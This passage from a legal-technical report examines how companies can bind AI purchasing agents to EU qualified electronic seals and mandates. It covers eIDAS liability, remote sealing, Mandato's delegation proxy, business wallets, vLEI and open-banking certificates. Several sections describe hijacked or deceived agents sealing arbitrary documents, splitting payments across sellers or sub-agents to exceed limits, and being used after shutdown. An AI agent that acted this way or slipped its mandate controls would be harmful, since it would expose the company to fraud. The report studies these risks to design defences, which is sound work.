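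However, Cedar receives an order, not the agent's files, and Alder's seal on the files does not prove that the order came from a program running them. The seal also does not cover what the agent reads or remembers after the files are sealed. If Alder seals the files on Monday and the agent reads a misleading web page on Tuesday, the agent's behaviour can change while the files remain intact. Gobert treats sealing software as a separate use that does not express consent, so Alder would not agree in advance to everything the agent buys by sealing it, and would have to seal the order as well.

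The recital also refers to assets "of the legal person", and the language model may belong to another company. If Alder only accesses the model over the internet, it has no model file to seal. The developer could seal the file, but that seal would carry the developer's name.

The European Commission's *Confirm it with an e-seal* illustrates this problem with a camera that seals every picture it takes, along with the time and place. The seal belongs to the camera's manufacturer and shows which model took the picture, but not who the photographer was. Similarly, if a software vendor built its own seal into every agent it sold, Cedar would learn who made the agent but not that Alder was using it.

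### When the provider has to pay

If Alder had nothing to do with the order, Cedar may want compensation from Hazel. Article 13 makes a provider liable for damage it causes intentionally or negligently by failing to meet its obligations under the Regulation. Anyone who suffers such damage can claim, so Cedar does not need a contract with Hazel.

A claimant must prove that a non-qualified provider acted intentionally or negligently, but the court presumes this of a qualified provider such as Hazel unless Hazel proves that it was not at fault. The presumption covers only fault, so Cedar presumably still has to prove that Hazel broke an obligation and that the breach caused a loss, under national rules on damages and procedure.

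Suppose an impostor applies for a certificate in Alder's name and Hazel issues it without checking whether the applicant represents Alder. Cedar accepts an order with the impostor's seal, delivers the data on credit and is never paid. Cedar's loss results from Hazel's failure to carry out the identity check that Article 24 requires. Hazel would have to show that it had not been negligent. It might succeed if it had instead followed every step and the impostor had used exceptionally good forgeries.

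Suppose that Hazel issued the certificate correctly, but Alder's agent ordered the wrong data, exceeded its limit or bought something Alder could not pay for. Hazel's duties do not cover Alder's orders or debts, so Article 13 gives neither Cedar nor Alder a claim. The case would be different if Hazel also managed Alder's seal creation device remotely and, in breach of its duties, let an outsider use it.

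A provider can also limit its liability by restricting how customers may use its service. It must tell customers about the restrictions in advance, and third parties must be able to recognise them. ENISA mentions that a certificate may contain a maximum transaction value. If Alder's certificate had a limit of 1,000 euros, Hazel would not be liable for damage caused by using it for a 5,000-euro order. Cedar should not mistake this limit for the agent's spending limit, which Alder sets separately.

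### What a qualified seal attests

A valid qualified seal on Alder's order indicates that a supervised provider certified a public key as Alder's. It also indicates that a person or program used the matching private key to seal exactly this data, in a certified device and while the certificate was valid. A court in any member state must therefore presume that the data came from Alder and has not changed since, unless someone proves otherwise.

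## How an AI agent can be connected to a company's seal key

A certified device holds the private key for a qualified seal and does not release it, so Alder cannot give its agent a copy. The agent must either request seals from the device or sign with a different key that Alder has vouched for. The choice affects what Cedar can prove later and how much harm the agent can do if someone takes it over.

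### The device that holds the key

Annex II of the eIDAS Regulation sets the requirements for signature devices, and Article 39 extends them to seal devices. The device must keep the key secret, ensure that it is practically unique, and let its rightful owner protect it against use by others. Companies usually meet these requirements with a smart card or a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that uses the key internally and outputs only the result. An intruder may be able to use the key but cannot copy it, as happened at DigiNotar.

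Alder can keep the device on its own premises or have Hazel run it remotely. Under Articles 29a and 39a, only a qualified provider may offer remote management as a qualified service. The provider may copy the key only for backup, must keep the copies as secure as the original, and may make no more copies than it needs to keep the service running. The firm that hosts Alder's agent can therefore manage Alder's qualified seal key only if it is also a qualified provider of this service.

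Until 21 May 2026, qualified providers could manage remote devices without a separate qualified status. The Tyche Institute's *Where eIDAS 2.0 puts remote signing on the map* (2026) counted 114 services with this status on the national trusted lists in mid-June, 46 of them for seals. Italy had 30 of the 46 and Austria four, while Germany, France and Spain had none. All 114 received their status between 18 May and 3 June. The institute links this timing to the new trusted-list format, but the May deadline probably explains it at least as well. A German company can still use an Austrian or Italian service.

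### How software obtains a seal

The Cloud Signature Consortium (2025), a non-profit association of companies and academic organisations, publishes a common interface for remote signing. Sealing an order through such an interface works roughly like this:

1. Alder's software logs in to Hazel's service with credentials agreed in advance and receives an access token, which is a temporary pass. One of the permitted login methods needs no person at all.
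2. The software calculates the hash of the order and requests authorisation to use Alder's key. At the stricter of two security levels, this authorisation is valid only for the data Alder wants to seal.
3. The software submits the hash. A module in front of the key checks the authorisation, and the device calculates the signature.
4. The service returns the signature, and the software attaches it to the order together with Alder's certificate.

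The stricter level also requires two authentication factors. A person might enter a PIN and a one-time code, but this is awkward for a server. That may be why an earlier version of the interface specification (Cloud Signature Consortium, 2023) had a separate chapter on authorising seals.

BankID's *Overview* describes a Norwegian service that signs hashes for companies with a key linked to the client software's login. According to BankID's *API specification changelog*, the service lowered its limit from 100 hashes per request to 50 in March 2026 and began enforcing single use of access tokens.

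In this process the device receives only the hash. An order for 40 euros and a guarantee for 4 million both produce a hash of the same length, often 32 bytes, and the device cannot determine which one it is sealing. In another version of the interface, the service receives the whole document, but it uses the document to prepare the file for signing, not to check whether Alder should make the purchase.

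Limiting an authorisation to one hash prevents a thief who intercepts it from using it for a different order. It does not protect against a hijacked agent, which can request a new authorisation for whatever the attacker wants.

Alder therefore has to check the content before the hash reaches Hazel. It could put a gatekeeper, a small program with fixed rules, between the agent and the sealing service, and give only the gatekeeper the login. The agent would submit a readable order, and the gatekeeper would check the seller, the amount and the order number before requesting a seal. The gatekeeper must calculate the hash itself, because otherwise a hijacked agent could show it an order for 40 euros and submit the hash of the guarantee.

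### Whether the company still controls the key

A person who signs needs sole control of the key, whereas Article 36 of eIDAS requires only that a company can use its sealing key "with a high level of confidence under its control". The difference is deliberate. The European Committee for Standardization's *Trustworthy Systems Supporting Server Signing* (2018) describes seals as having "a lower level of sole control", and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1567* repeats the contrast for remote devices. None of the three texts mentions an agent that decides for itself what to seal.

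If Alder has no gatekeeper and its agent can obtain a seal at any time without human review, there are still good arguments that Alder controls the key. In a report on seal devices, CEN (2019) accepts that an organisation, and not just an individual, may have control. It allows "authorized applications" to use the key, and the arrangements it lists include unlimited signatures on data that nobody has defined in advance. ETSI (2024), in the standard that the Commission has chosen for remote devices from August 2027, allows the signer to be a device or system that a company operates. On this view, the agent is one more authorised application, which Alder connected and can disconnect.

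Another rule in the ETSI standard suggests that its drafters did not think every company seal needed a human decision. The rule covers services that create a key for a single session and link it directly to an identity check. If a company uses such a key, a person with authority to act for it must explicitly approve the specific documents, and ticking a box is not enough. An unattended agent could not meet this requirement, but the standard imposes it only for single-session keys.

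The opposite reading is that Alder controls the key only if it also controls what the key is used for. An invoicing server seals what Alder's accounting system produces under rules Alder wrote, whereas an AI agent also acts on text written by strangers. If the author of a web page can make the agent seal any document they choose, that author is in effect using Alder's key, and Annex II requires protection against that. The ETSI standard also allows the key to be used only with the signer's consent, and Alder presumably consented to purchases of data, not to anything a web page might suggest.

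The first reading seems to fit the text better. Article 36 concerns Alder's ability to use the key, not the quality of its decisions, and the ETSI rule does not clearly require separate consent for every document. If Alder lost control of the key whenever its agent was deceived, it would also lose control whenever a clerk was deceived, and many ordinary seals would be in doubt. The second reading is more convincing in extreme cases, such as when an agent browses the open web and can have any hash sealed, with no limit and no log. It is hard to see how Alder could then have a "high level of confidence" in its control.

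If Alder had lost control of the seal key, the seal would not be advanced and so could not be qualified, and Cedar would lose the presumption in Article 35. Alder would then have a reason to argue that its own security was poor, much as it might with a lapsed device certification. On either reading, a gatekeeper would strengthen the case that Alder had control.

### A seal on every payment

In the first design, the agent has the device seal every order. The sealed data should include the buyer, the seller, the amount, a unique order number and the account or wallet that will pay.

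Banks and blockchains accept only their own forms of authorisation, so the seal does not normally move any money. The agent or its payment provider authorises the transfer with a second key or login that it holds. If the sealed order does not identify the payment, Cedar may have an order for 40 euros and a transfer of 40 euros with nothing to connect them.

Cedar learns that this exact order came from Alder, and the presumption in Article 35 covers every order separately. Cedar does not learn whether an agent or an employee placed the order, or whether it was within Alder's limits.

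A hijacked agent could spend whatever the payment account allows. Without a gatekeeper, it could also obtain Alder's qualified seal on contracts, false invoices or statements to a bank, with up to 50 documents per request under BankID's limit. Alder's spending limits would not restrict the sealing, because these documents are not payments. The harm could easily be much greater than the balance in the agent's wallet.

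This design also requires a call to the sealing service for every purchase, which is hard to justify when a payment is worth less than ten cents, as most x402 payments are. Chan and colleagues ask whether it would be better to link groups of actions to an identity than single ones. Alder could do this with a Merkle tree, a method of combining many hashes into one. With 1,024 orders, the software combines their hashes in pairs to get 512 new hashes, then pairs those, and after ten rounds has a single hash for the device to seal. To prove that its order was in the batch, Cedar needs the order, the seal and ten other hashes, which take up 320 bytes at 32 bytes each.

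The seal does not exist until the batch is complete, so Cedar must either wait or deliver the data before it has the proof. Batches are better suited to records that someone may need later.

### One seal on the agent's key

In the second design, the agent has its own key pair. Alder seals a short statement once, for example that a certain public key belongs to a purchasing agent Alder operates. If the agent pays from a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that can hold money), Alder can seal the contract's address instead.

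The agent signs its orders with its own private key. On a blockchain, the same key can also sign the payment, which lets Cedar connect the payment directly to the sealed statement. With a bank transfer, the agent's key signs only the order.

Cedar validates the seal on first contact and stores the result. For later orders, it checks the agent's signature, which takes a small fraction of a second and doesn't require a call to Hazel. Cedar still needs a way to find out whether Alder has withdrawn the statement. An impostor can copy the statement but cannot sign orders without the agent's private key.

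This partly answers the question Chan and colleagues leave open of how to verify that a certificate belongs to the agent one is dealing with. The signature identifies the key, but Alder could replace the language model and keep the same key, or let ten copies of the agent share it.

The proof is weaker for individual orders, because the presumption in Article 35 covers Alder's statement about the key but not what the agent signs with that key. The agent's signature probably counts as a simple seal by Alder, and arguably as an advanced one, since the sealed statement identifies Alder. The signature is not a qualified seal, so if Alder denies an order, Cedar has to prove where the order came from.

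A hijacked agent could not get Alder's seal on anything. But the statement contains no limit, so the agent could empty its wallet and order on credit from any seller who accepts the statement. If the agent's key is in ordinary computer memory, an attacker may be able to copy it and keep using it after Alder switches the agent off.

### A sealed mandate with limits

In the third design, Alder seals a mandate that names the agent key and states what the agent may buy, up to what amount and until when. As in the second design, the agent key signs the orders, and possibly the payments.

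Cedar learns which company is behind the key and what that company has allowed, so it can reject an order for 120 euros. Alder would find it hard to deny having set the limit, because the presumption in Article 35 covers the mandate. But if Alder denies an order, Cedar has the same burden of proof as with a sealed statement about the key.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a system of this kind, in which a company can sign the mandate with its seal. Someone who hijacks the agent could spend at most what the mandate allows, which for Alder would be 5,000 euros in a month, or fifty payments of 100 euros.

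The figure is correct only if something enforces the monthly limit, which no single seller can check. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could pay 100 euros to each of 80 sellers, or 8,000 euros in all. Racioppi's solution is a proxy, a program that all the agent's actions must pass through. It keeps the running total and blocks anything the mandate does not allow, without using a language model to decide. The system is still being built, and Racioppi has published a plan for measuring its speed and reliability but no results. Alder's payment provider could also enforce the total if the agent has no other way to pay.

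Even a perfectly enforced mandate does not prevent bad purchases within its limits. In Racioppi's words, the constraints bound "authority, not judgment".

### Why the company cannot issue certificates to its agents

It might seem simpler for Alder to issue its agent a certificate, as Hazel did for Alder. Cedar's software could then follow the chain from the Austrian trusted list through Hazel and Alder to the agent.

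The law rules this out for qualified certificates, because Alder is not a qualified provider and the agent is not a legal person.

Alder also faces a technical obstacle to issuing a certificate to its agent. Certificates in the usual format, X.509, indicate whether their holder may issue further certificates, and Alder's is an end certificate, which does not allow this. Alder could still sign a file that looked like a certificate for its agent, and the signature would be mathematically correct, but properly written software would reject the certificate chain. Without this check, any customer of Hazel's could issue a certificate in a bank's name. In 2002 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed that Microsoft's Internet Explorer failed to make the check, so the owner of an ordinary website certificate could impersonate other websites.

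A sealed statement or mandate avoids the problem because it is an ordinary document that contains a public key, so standard software can validate Alder's seal on it. Cedar needs additional software to read the document and check the agent's orders against it, and both companies must agree on the document's format.

Alder could also buy a separate seal certificate for each agent. The CEN report allows a company to use different keys for different applications. Every certificate would still name Alder, but Alder could revoke a compromised agent's certificate without affecting the rest of its business.

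### Comparing the three designs

| | A seal on every payment | One seal on the agent's key | A sealed mandate with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One sealing operation per order, or per batch | One sealing operation per agent key | One sealing operation per mandate, plus a system to enforce the total |
| Speed | A call to the sealing device before each order, or a delay until the batch is complete | Fast after the first check | Fast after the first check, with a small delay if a proxy checks each order |
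| Exposure if someone hijacks the agent | The payment account, plus any document the agent can have sealed | The payment account and any credit that sellers give | The limits in the mandate, if something enforces them |
| Strength of proof | Presumption of origin and integrity for each order | Presumption for the link between Alder and the key, but not for each order | Presumption for the link and the limits, but not for each order |

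Sealing each of 125 monthly orders would take 1,500 operations a year, while sealing a new mandate every month would take 12. For purchases of 40 euros, the mandate is probably the better choice, since Cedar can limit its risk by refusing to deliver until it has been paid. For a rare order of 50,000 euros on credit, the presumption is worth much more and the cost of one seal hardly matters. Alder could exclude such orders from the agent's mandate and have an employee approve them before the gatekeeper requests a seal.

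## How a company delegates limited payment authority to an agent

An employee can follow an instruction such as "buy the data we need at a reasonable price", but no fixed rule can test a payment against it. A mandate for an AI agent therefore has to consist of limits that a program can check. Mandato, the system Racioppi is developing, shows in detail what such a mandate could contain. The name comes from the Italian contract of mandate, under which one person acts in the name and on behalf of another.

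### The parts of a mandate

Racioppi defines a mandate *M* as a list of eight items:

*M* = (*id*, *P*, *A*, *Σ*, *Γ*, *V*, *D*, *σ*)

The right-hand column shows how Alder might fill them in.

| Item | Meaning | Alder's mandate |
|---|---|---|
| *id* | A unique identifier | ALDER-2026-12 |
| *P* | The principal, who grants the authority | Alder, as named in its seal certificate |
| *A* | The agent | The purchasing agent's public key, the installation it runs on and the model version |
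| *Σ* | The scope: which tools the agent may use, and how | Payments of up to 100 euros and 5,000 euros in total |
| *Γ* | Conditions on the circumstances | Only from Alder's own servers, for the purpose "market data" |
| *V* | The period of validity | 1 to 31 December 2026 |
| *D* | The delegation policy | The agent may appoint sub-agents, but they may not appoint others |
| *σ* | The principal's signature over the other seven items | Alder's qualified seal |

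Before Alder seals the mandate, software puts the first seven items into a standard layout, because a stray space would otherwise change the hash.

The entry for the agent records which model version Alder approved, but Cedar cannot tell from the agent's signature whether that version placed the order.

The scope consists of one or more grants, each with four parts:

*g* = (*τ*, *Π*, *κ*, *q*)

Here *τ* is the tool, such as the function that makes payments, and *Π* is a set of constraints on its use, such as a maximum amount or a list of sellers. The oversight class *κ* is "auto" if the agent may act alone, "confirm" if it needs a person's approval, and "forbid" if it may not act at all. The optional quota *q* limits the total or the frequency.

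Alder's payment grant allows up to 100 euros per payment to sellers on an approved list, which includes Cedar. The grant's class is "auto" and its quota is 5,000 euros. In the paper's example, a quota covers the mandate's whole period of validity, so Alder would do best to issue a new mandate each month. A year-long mandate with the same quota would limit the agent to 5,000 euros for the whole year.

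Racioppi deliberately keeps the constraints simple. A constraint can require an exact value, a value from a list, a number within a range, an identifier with a given prefix, or the presence or absence of a field. A program can evaluate these quickly and explain each result in one line, but Alder cannot write "at most the market price" or "only data we do not already have". An agent could mistakenly buy the same 40-euro data set from Cedar 125 times in a month without exceeding any limit.

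### Permit, escalate or deny

Mandato's proxy, the program between the agent and its tools, compares each request with the mandate. A grant fits a request if the mandate is genuine and in force, the conditions are met, the tool matches, every constraint holds and the quota is not exhausted. The decision then follows a simple rule:

- Permit the request if at least one fitting grant has the class "auto".
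- Escalate it to a person if a fitting grant has the class "confirm".
- Deny it in every other case.

Suppose Alder adds a grant of class "confirm" for subscriptions, because they commit the company for longer. The proxy would permit a payment of 40 euros to Cedar but hold a subscription request until an employee approved it. The employee would see the request next to the mandate clause that requires approval. The proxy would deny a payment of 120 euros, or one of 40 euros to a seller not on the list, because no grant covers either. It also denies a request if it cannot verify a signature or does not recognise the tool.

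If Alder allowed automatic payments to every seller and added a "forbid" grant for one it distrusted, the rule as written would still permit payments to that seller, because one fitting "auto" grant is enough. Alder would have to exclude the seller from the broader grant. The word "exhausted" is slightly ambiguous. If the agent has spent 4,980 euros, its quota is not yet exhausted, but another 40 euros would exceed it by bringing the total to 5,020. The proxy therefore has to count the requested payment as well as the earlier ones.

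The proxy can enforce the mandate only if the agent cannot bypass it. Racioppi's solution is to have the tools accept connections only from the proxy. This works for a payment service that Alder reaches through such a tool. It would not work if the agent held the key to a blockchain wallet, since the blockchain accepts any payment with a valid signature. Alder would then have to keep the wallet key behind the proxy or use a wallet that enforces its own limits.

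Racioppi has not yet tested this design, but the evaluation plan sets criteria for success. One is that in 95% of automatic decisions, the proxy should add no more than 5% to the time a tool typically takes, or a tenth of a second for a two-second payment call. Another test will count how many of the first users' rules the simple constraints can express. That test may matter more than speed, because a company will probably leave out a limit it cannot express.

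### Passing authority on to another agent

Alder's agent might appoint a sub-agent to collect share prices and give it a smaller budget. To do this, the agent uses its own key to sign a sub-mandate that names the sub-agent's key and sets its limits.

Racioppi allows such a sub-mandate only if it is at least as narrow as the mandate above it. With a prime mark for the items of the sub-mandate, the conditions are:

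*Σ*′ ⊆ *Σ*, *Γ*′ ⊇ *Γ*, *V*′ ⊆ *V*

A sub-mandate may not have a wider scope or a longer period of validity than the original mandate. It may add conditions, because each one rules out some payments, but it may not remove any. It also may not change "confirm" to "auto", because the agent could then remove human approval by appointing someone else.

The scope formula, *Σ*′ ⊆ *Σ*, presumably means that the main mandate must also allow every payment the sub-mandate allows. Taken literally, it would require the sub-mandate to copy its grants unchanged from the main mandate, so a sub-mandate could not lower a limit of 100 euros to 50.

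Suppose that the sub-agent may spend 1,000 euros a month and 50 euros per payment. It sends Cedar an order for 40 euros, together with both mandates. Cedar has to check the whole chain:

1. It validates Alder's seal on the main mandate.
2. It checks that the agent named there signed the sub-mandate, and that the delegation policy allowed this.
3. It compares the two mandates to make sure that the sub-mandate is no wider in any respect.
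4. It checks the sub-agent's signature on the order and compares the order with the sub-mandate.

The 40-euro order passes, but a 60-euro order fails at the last step, even though Alder's agent could have placed it under the main mandate.

If Cedar looked only at the sub-mandate, a hijacked agent could write one for 10,000 euros and sign it correctly. Only a comparison with the main mandate would expose it. That comparison resembles the check that stops an ordinary certificate holder from issuing certificates to others.

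To check the chain, Cedar has to see the main mandate, so it learns that Alder's agent may pay up to 100 euros for data that Cedar sells for 40. Cedar might be tempted to raise its price. Cedar's evidence is also weaker than it would be with a mandate directly from Alder, because the presumption in Article 35 of the eIDAS Regulation covers the main mandate, which has Alder's qualified seal, but not the sub-mandate, which has only the agent's signature. Alder could fix this by sealing important sub-mandates itself.

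### Why valid sub-mandates can add up to too much

Suppose Alder's agent, which can spend up to 5,000 euros a month, appoints six sub-agents and lets each spend up to 1,000 euros a month. Each sub-mandate is valid because it is below the agent's own limit, but together the sub-agents can spend 6,000 euros a month.

If the main agent's own purchases were counted separately, it could spend another 5,000 euros and bring the total to 11,000. If Alder's delegation policy allowed a further level, each of the six agents could appoint six more with 1,000 euros each, and those 36 new agents could spend 36,000 euros.

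Narrowing works for the 100-euro limit because the limit applies to each payment separately. If the main mandate allows every payment that a sub-mandate allows, nobody can exceed the limit. A monthly limit depends on the total of all payments, including those by sub-agents whose mandates Cedar has never checked. Comparing one sub-mandate with the main mandate therefore cannot show whether total payments will stay within the monthly limit.

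Alder could divide the budget in advance and let its agent hand out a total of no more than 5,000 euros, enough for five sub-agents with 1,000 euros each. This is safe but inflexible. If one sub-agent needs only 200 euros, its other 800 remain unused even if another runs out.

A shared counter avoids this by counting every payment towards both the sub-agent's own 1,000-euro limit and Alder's 5,000-euro limit. Suppose five sub-agents have spent 980 euros each and a sixth has spent 80, for a shared total of 4,980 euros. If the sixth then tries to buy something from Cedar for 40 euros, its own total would be only 120 euros, but the shared total would reach 5,020, so the proxy has to refuse.

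The counter must also check the limit and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, two sub-agents could each request 40 euros at the same moment when the total stood at 4,940 euros. The proxy would approve both requests because each fits within the limit on its own, and the total would again reach 5,020. If a payment fails, the counter has to release the reserved amount.

Racioppi has not yet settled how quotas interact with delegation, which is one of six open design points in Mandato's specification. The current model covers only mandates from a single authority, and the paper leaves conflicting quotas between organisations for later work. This matters if Alder's sub-agents run at other companies, each with its own proxy.

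Cedar could not see Alder's counter, even if the counter were perfect. Alder's proxy could send Cedar a short signed confirmation that it has reserved 40 euros for this order. A simpler remedy is to keep only 5,000 euros in the account from which all the agents pay. This caps what they can pay, although they could still order more on credit.

### Who at the company may grant the authority

The example so far assumes that Alder decided to give its agent 5,000 euros a month, but a company can only decide through people. Suppose a developer with the login for Alder's sealing service writes a mandate for 50,000 euros a month and has it sealed. The seal is genuine, but it does not show that the developer had the power to commit the company to that spending.

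Hazel, the provider, checked once that the person who applied for Alder's certificate could act for the company, but it does not check who uses the key afterwards. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, see the same gap in the common protocols for AI agents, which can establish that an agent had technical authorisation but not whether anyone validly granted its authority. Contract law determines whether Alder would have to pay anyway, but Cedar would still prefer to know beforehand whether the agent's authority was valid.

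In Racioppi's model, the principal can be a role within an organisation, such as head of purchasing, as long as it is tied to a verifiable identity. The finance director could also add a qualified signature to the mandate next to Alder's seal, so that Cedar would know who approved it. Cedar would still need evidence that the director is authorised to represent Alder, because the signature proves only the director's name.

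Evidence of a director's authority is usually in the business register. Cedar can look up Alder by its registration number and see who may represent the company, and whether one director can do so alone or two must act together. This is slow for a person and awkward for software, because every country presents the information differently. But a purchasing manager's power to spend 50,000 euros a year is often not in the register.

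The 2024 amendment to the eIDAS Regulation introduced a more convenient form of evidence, the electronic attestation of attributes. This is a signed statement that a person or company has a certain property, such as a professional qualification or an address. It can come from a qualified provider or from a public body responsible for the official source, such as a business register. The Regulation's list of attributes includes powers to represent a company. As the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of European Business Wallets* (2026) explains, member states must let qualified providers verify these attributes electronically when a user asks.

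Hazel could therefore check the Belgian register and attest that Alder's finance director may represent the company alone. Cedar would validate the attestation much as it validates a seal, and compare the name in it with the signature on the mandate. But if no official source records the director's power, Alder has to provide the evidence itself.

A 2024 EU directive on company law also creates a standard digital power of attorney, mainly for formal procedures in other member states, such as registering a branch. Alder could use it to name a person as its representative, but could not name an AI agent, because an agent is not a legal person.

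### The proposed European Business Wallet

A planned EU law would bring many of these documents together. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of European Business Wallets*, COM(2025) 838, describes a digital tool that companies could use to identify themselves, exchange official documents, and manage "representation rights and mandates". Using it would be optional for companies, but public bodies would have to accept it.

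The law on European Business Wallets has not been adopted yet. The member states agreed their position in the Council on 9 June 2026. MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* (2026) reported on 10 September that members of the European Parliament had approved an amended draft. At the end of October, BILL's *Establishment of European Business Wallets*, an automated tracker, still listed the proposal as under negotiation between Parliament and Council. The member states want a final agreement before the end of 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European business wallets*. The Council's text would give the Commission a year after the law enters into force to set the technical standards, so Alder is unlikely to have such a wallet before 2028.

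A wallet would let Alder create qualified seals and store attestations about its directors. It would also identify Alder by its European Unique Identifier, a number that about 18 million companies already have. Using this identifier should reduce mismatches between VAT and trade-register numbers.

The proposal is less helpful on authority than the Commission's description suggests. The Council of the EU would let a company authorise several users to operate its wallet, but under recital 18 these authorisations are "of a technical nature" and neither create nor limit a power of attorney. The Council's negotiators added this exception late to address member states' remaining concerns. If Alder's developer had permission to seal documents in the wallet, Cedar could conclude that the developer was able to seal the mandate, but not that the developer was entitled to grant it.

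Article 4 of the Council of the EU's text gives qualified services used through the wallet the same legal effect as actions "lawfully carried out" on paper or in person. This probably does not give the signer authority to act for the company, because a developer who had no power to sign a paper mandate would not gain it by using a wallet.

AI agents have an uncertain place in the proposal. Under the Council's definition, a wallet user must be a natural or legal person, so Alder could not register its agent as one. However, wallets would have to support interaction "without manual intervention", and Alder could presumably connect its agent as software that works for an authorised user. Recital 28 mentions "agentic AI" as an example of a new use that future technical standards could enable, but contains no rules for agents.

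Biometric Update's *EU can rein in AI agents with EUDI Wallets and business wallets* reports that WE BUILD, a consortium that works on these wallets, has called for a coordinated EU approach to AI agents, with particular attention to payments.

Under the Council of the EU's text, a company could have its wallet provider issue attestations on its behalf about facts for which the company is the primary source, and could link them to other attestations in a chain. Alder is the primary source for its agent's limits, so it could have the provider issue an attestation of the 100-euro limit and link it to one about the director who approved it. Because wallets must support selective disclosure, Alder might show Cedar only the parts Cedar needed and keep the list of other sellers private.

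The proposal also requires wallet providers to detect and prevent "over-delegation" in real time. However, its definitions do not include the term, and the duty concerns users' access to the wallet. A provider could probably comply without adding up the euro amounts involved, which would leave the problem of the six sub-agents unsolved.

Differences between countries will also remain a difficulty. *European business wallets*, an opinion from the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups, calls for more harmonised mandate structures. Without them, Cedar's software could receive attestations from every member state in the same format and still have to work out what each country means by a power to represent.

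### The vLEI, an alternative outside eIDAS

Companies that do not want to wait can use the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI) from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), the non-profit organisation that oversees the LEI system. A vLEI is a digital credential that lets a company prove that an LEI is its own. An ordinary LEI cannot prove this because it is a public reference number that anyone can copy into a message.

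The system is a chain of credentials. GLEIF authorises issuers, an issuer gives Alder a credential containing Alder's LEI, and further credentials link named people to their roles at Alder. One type covers official positions such as director, which the issuer has to verify. Another covers roles that depend on the situation, such as purchasing manager, and Alder can issue these itself. If the purchasing manager signs the agent's mandate with this credential, Cedar can trace the signature to a person, a role and a company, whereas a seal certificate names only the company.

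The standard role credentials are meant for people and contain no spending limit, so Alder would still need a separate mandate for its agent. If Alder issues the role credential itself, Cedar depends on Alder's procedures for deciding who gets one.

GLEIF calls its issuers "qualified", but this is its own term and does not make them qualified providers under eIDAS, so a vLEI signature does not by itself carry the presumption in Article 35. Cedar would also need different software, because the vLEI uses neither X.509 certificates nor the EU trusted lists. Only around three million organisations worldwide have an LEI, far fewer than have a European Unique Identifier.

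Alder can combine the two systems by putting its qualified seal on the mandate and having the purchasing manager sign it with a vLEI credential. Cedar would have to check that both refer to the same company, because the seal certificate contains Alder's Belgian register number while the vLEI contains its LEI. The public LEI database normally lists a company's register number too, so Cedar's software can do this check automatically.

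## How payment systems identify the sender today

In open banking, a customer lets a licensed outside firm read their bank account or start payments from it. Since September 2019, EU rules have required these firms to identify themselves to banks with qualified certificates. The firm's software connects directly to the bank's, so this is the closest existing model for an AI agent that identifies its company with a seal. Newer payment schemes for agents mostly identify the sender in other ways.

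### The licensed firm's certificate

Article 34 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 requires payment firms to identify themselves with a qualified certificate for seals or for websites. The certificate must contain the firm's authorisation number, its role and the name of its supervisor. The rule supplements the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which a new Payment Services Regulation is due to replace.

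This seems to conflict with Article 38 of the eIDAS Regulation, which prohibits requiring a seal certificate to contain more than Annex III lists. Presumably the two are compatible because a certificate without the extra details is still qualified, even though it doesn't work for open banking.

ETSI's *Certificate Profiles and TSP Policy Requirements for Open Banking* (TS 119 495, 2026) defines the format. Suppose Rowan, a Belgian firm, is licensed to start payments for customers. Its identifier might be PSDBE-NBB-1234.567.890, one of ETSI's samples. This works like the identifier in Alder's certificate, but starts with "PSD" and also names the supervisor, here the National Bank of Belgium (NBB). A separate field contains the role code PSP_PI, for payment initiation. Other codes cover firms that only read account data, issue card-based payment instruments or hold customers' accounts.

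The provider that issues the certificate must check all this against information from the supervisor, such as a public register, and repeat the check before each renewal. Alder has no payment licence, so it cannot get one of these certificates. Its ordinary seal certificate would not give its agent access to a bank's open-banking interface.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates the national supervisors of banks and payment firms. *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on the use of eIDAS certificates* (2018) explains how website certificates differ from seal certificates. A website certificate protects data only while it travels between the two computers. It lets the bank be sure who it is talking to, but the bank cannot prove this to anyone else afterwards. A seal stays with the data and can serve as evidence years later, but it does not encrypt anything. The bank may choose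 which type to require, and the EBA recommends using both.

However, an open-banking seal need not be a qualified seal. ETSI asked whether firms had to take on the considerable extra burden of keeping the key in a qualified seal creation device. The EBA's *Requirement on the use of a Qualified Certificate for Electronic Seals (QSealC)* says they do not. If Rowan keeps its key on an ordinary server, its seal is an advanced seal with a qualified certificate, and the presumption in Article 35 of the eIDAS Regulation does not apply. Alder's qualified seal on a 40-euro order would have a stronger legal effect than many seals that banks rely on.

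### One sealed payment request

Suppose Alder wants to pay Cedar 40 euros from its account at Linden, an invented bank, and Alder's agent asks Rowan to start the payment. Interfaces differ in detail, but a sealed request works roughly like this:

1. Rowan's server opens an encrypted connection to Linden's, and each server checks the other's website certificate.
2. Rowan's software writes a request with Alder's account number, Cedar's name and account number, the amount and a unique request number. It seals the request and attaches the certificate.
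3. Linden's software validates the certificate through the EU trusted lists, much as Cedar's software does with Alder's. It also confirms that the certificate contains the role PSP_PI. If Rowan had a licence only to read accounts, Linden would refuse the payment request.
4. Linden's software checks the seal and rejects any request number it has seen before.
5. Linden normally asks Alder to approve the payment through strong customer authentication, which combines two factors such as a device and a PIN. It then transfers the money.

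Linden can later show that Rowan requested exactly this payment. Rowan's seal does not show that Alder asked for it, because the certificate contains nothing about Rowan's customers. According to the EBA's opinion, PSD2 does not oblige banks to request certificates from customers. Cedar receives an ordinary bank transfer without Rowan's sealed request and has to match the payment to the order using the payment reference.

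Payment law also uses "agent" in an older sense, for a person or company that acts for a payment firm. The rules for these agents were not written with software agents in mind. If such an agent contacts Linden on Rowan's behalf, the certificate must clearly identify Rowan, and Linden need not identify the agent. Rowan remains fully liable for what the agent does. The EBA wants supervisors to encourage firms to use a separate certificate for each agent, so that revoking one agent's certificate does not interrupt the others.

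Some in the industry proposed a "guestbook", where a firm would present its certificate once at a central point and later access accounts without the bank knowing which firm it was. The EBA (2019) rejected the idea that August, partly because PSD2 requires a firm to identify itself "every time a payment is initiated". A single seal on an agent's key avoids this problem if the agent signs each order with that key.

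### When the certificate outlives the licence

A certificate can be valid for two years or more, and a supervisor can withdraw the holder's licence at any time during that period. If the National Bank of Belgium withdrew Rowan's licence, Rowan's certificate would still pass every technical check until the provider revoked it.

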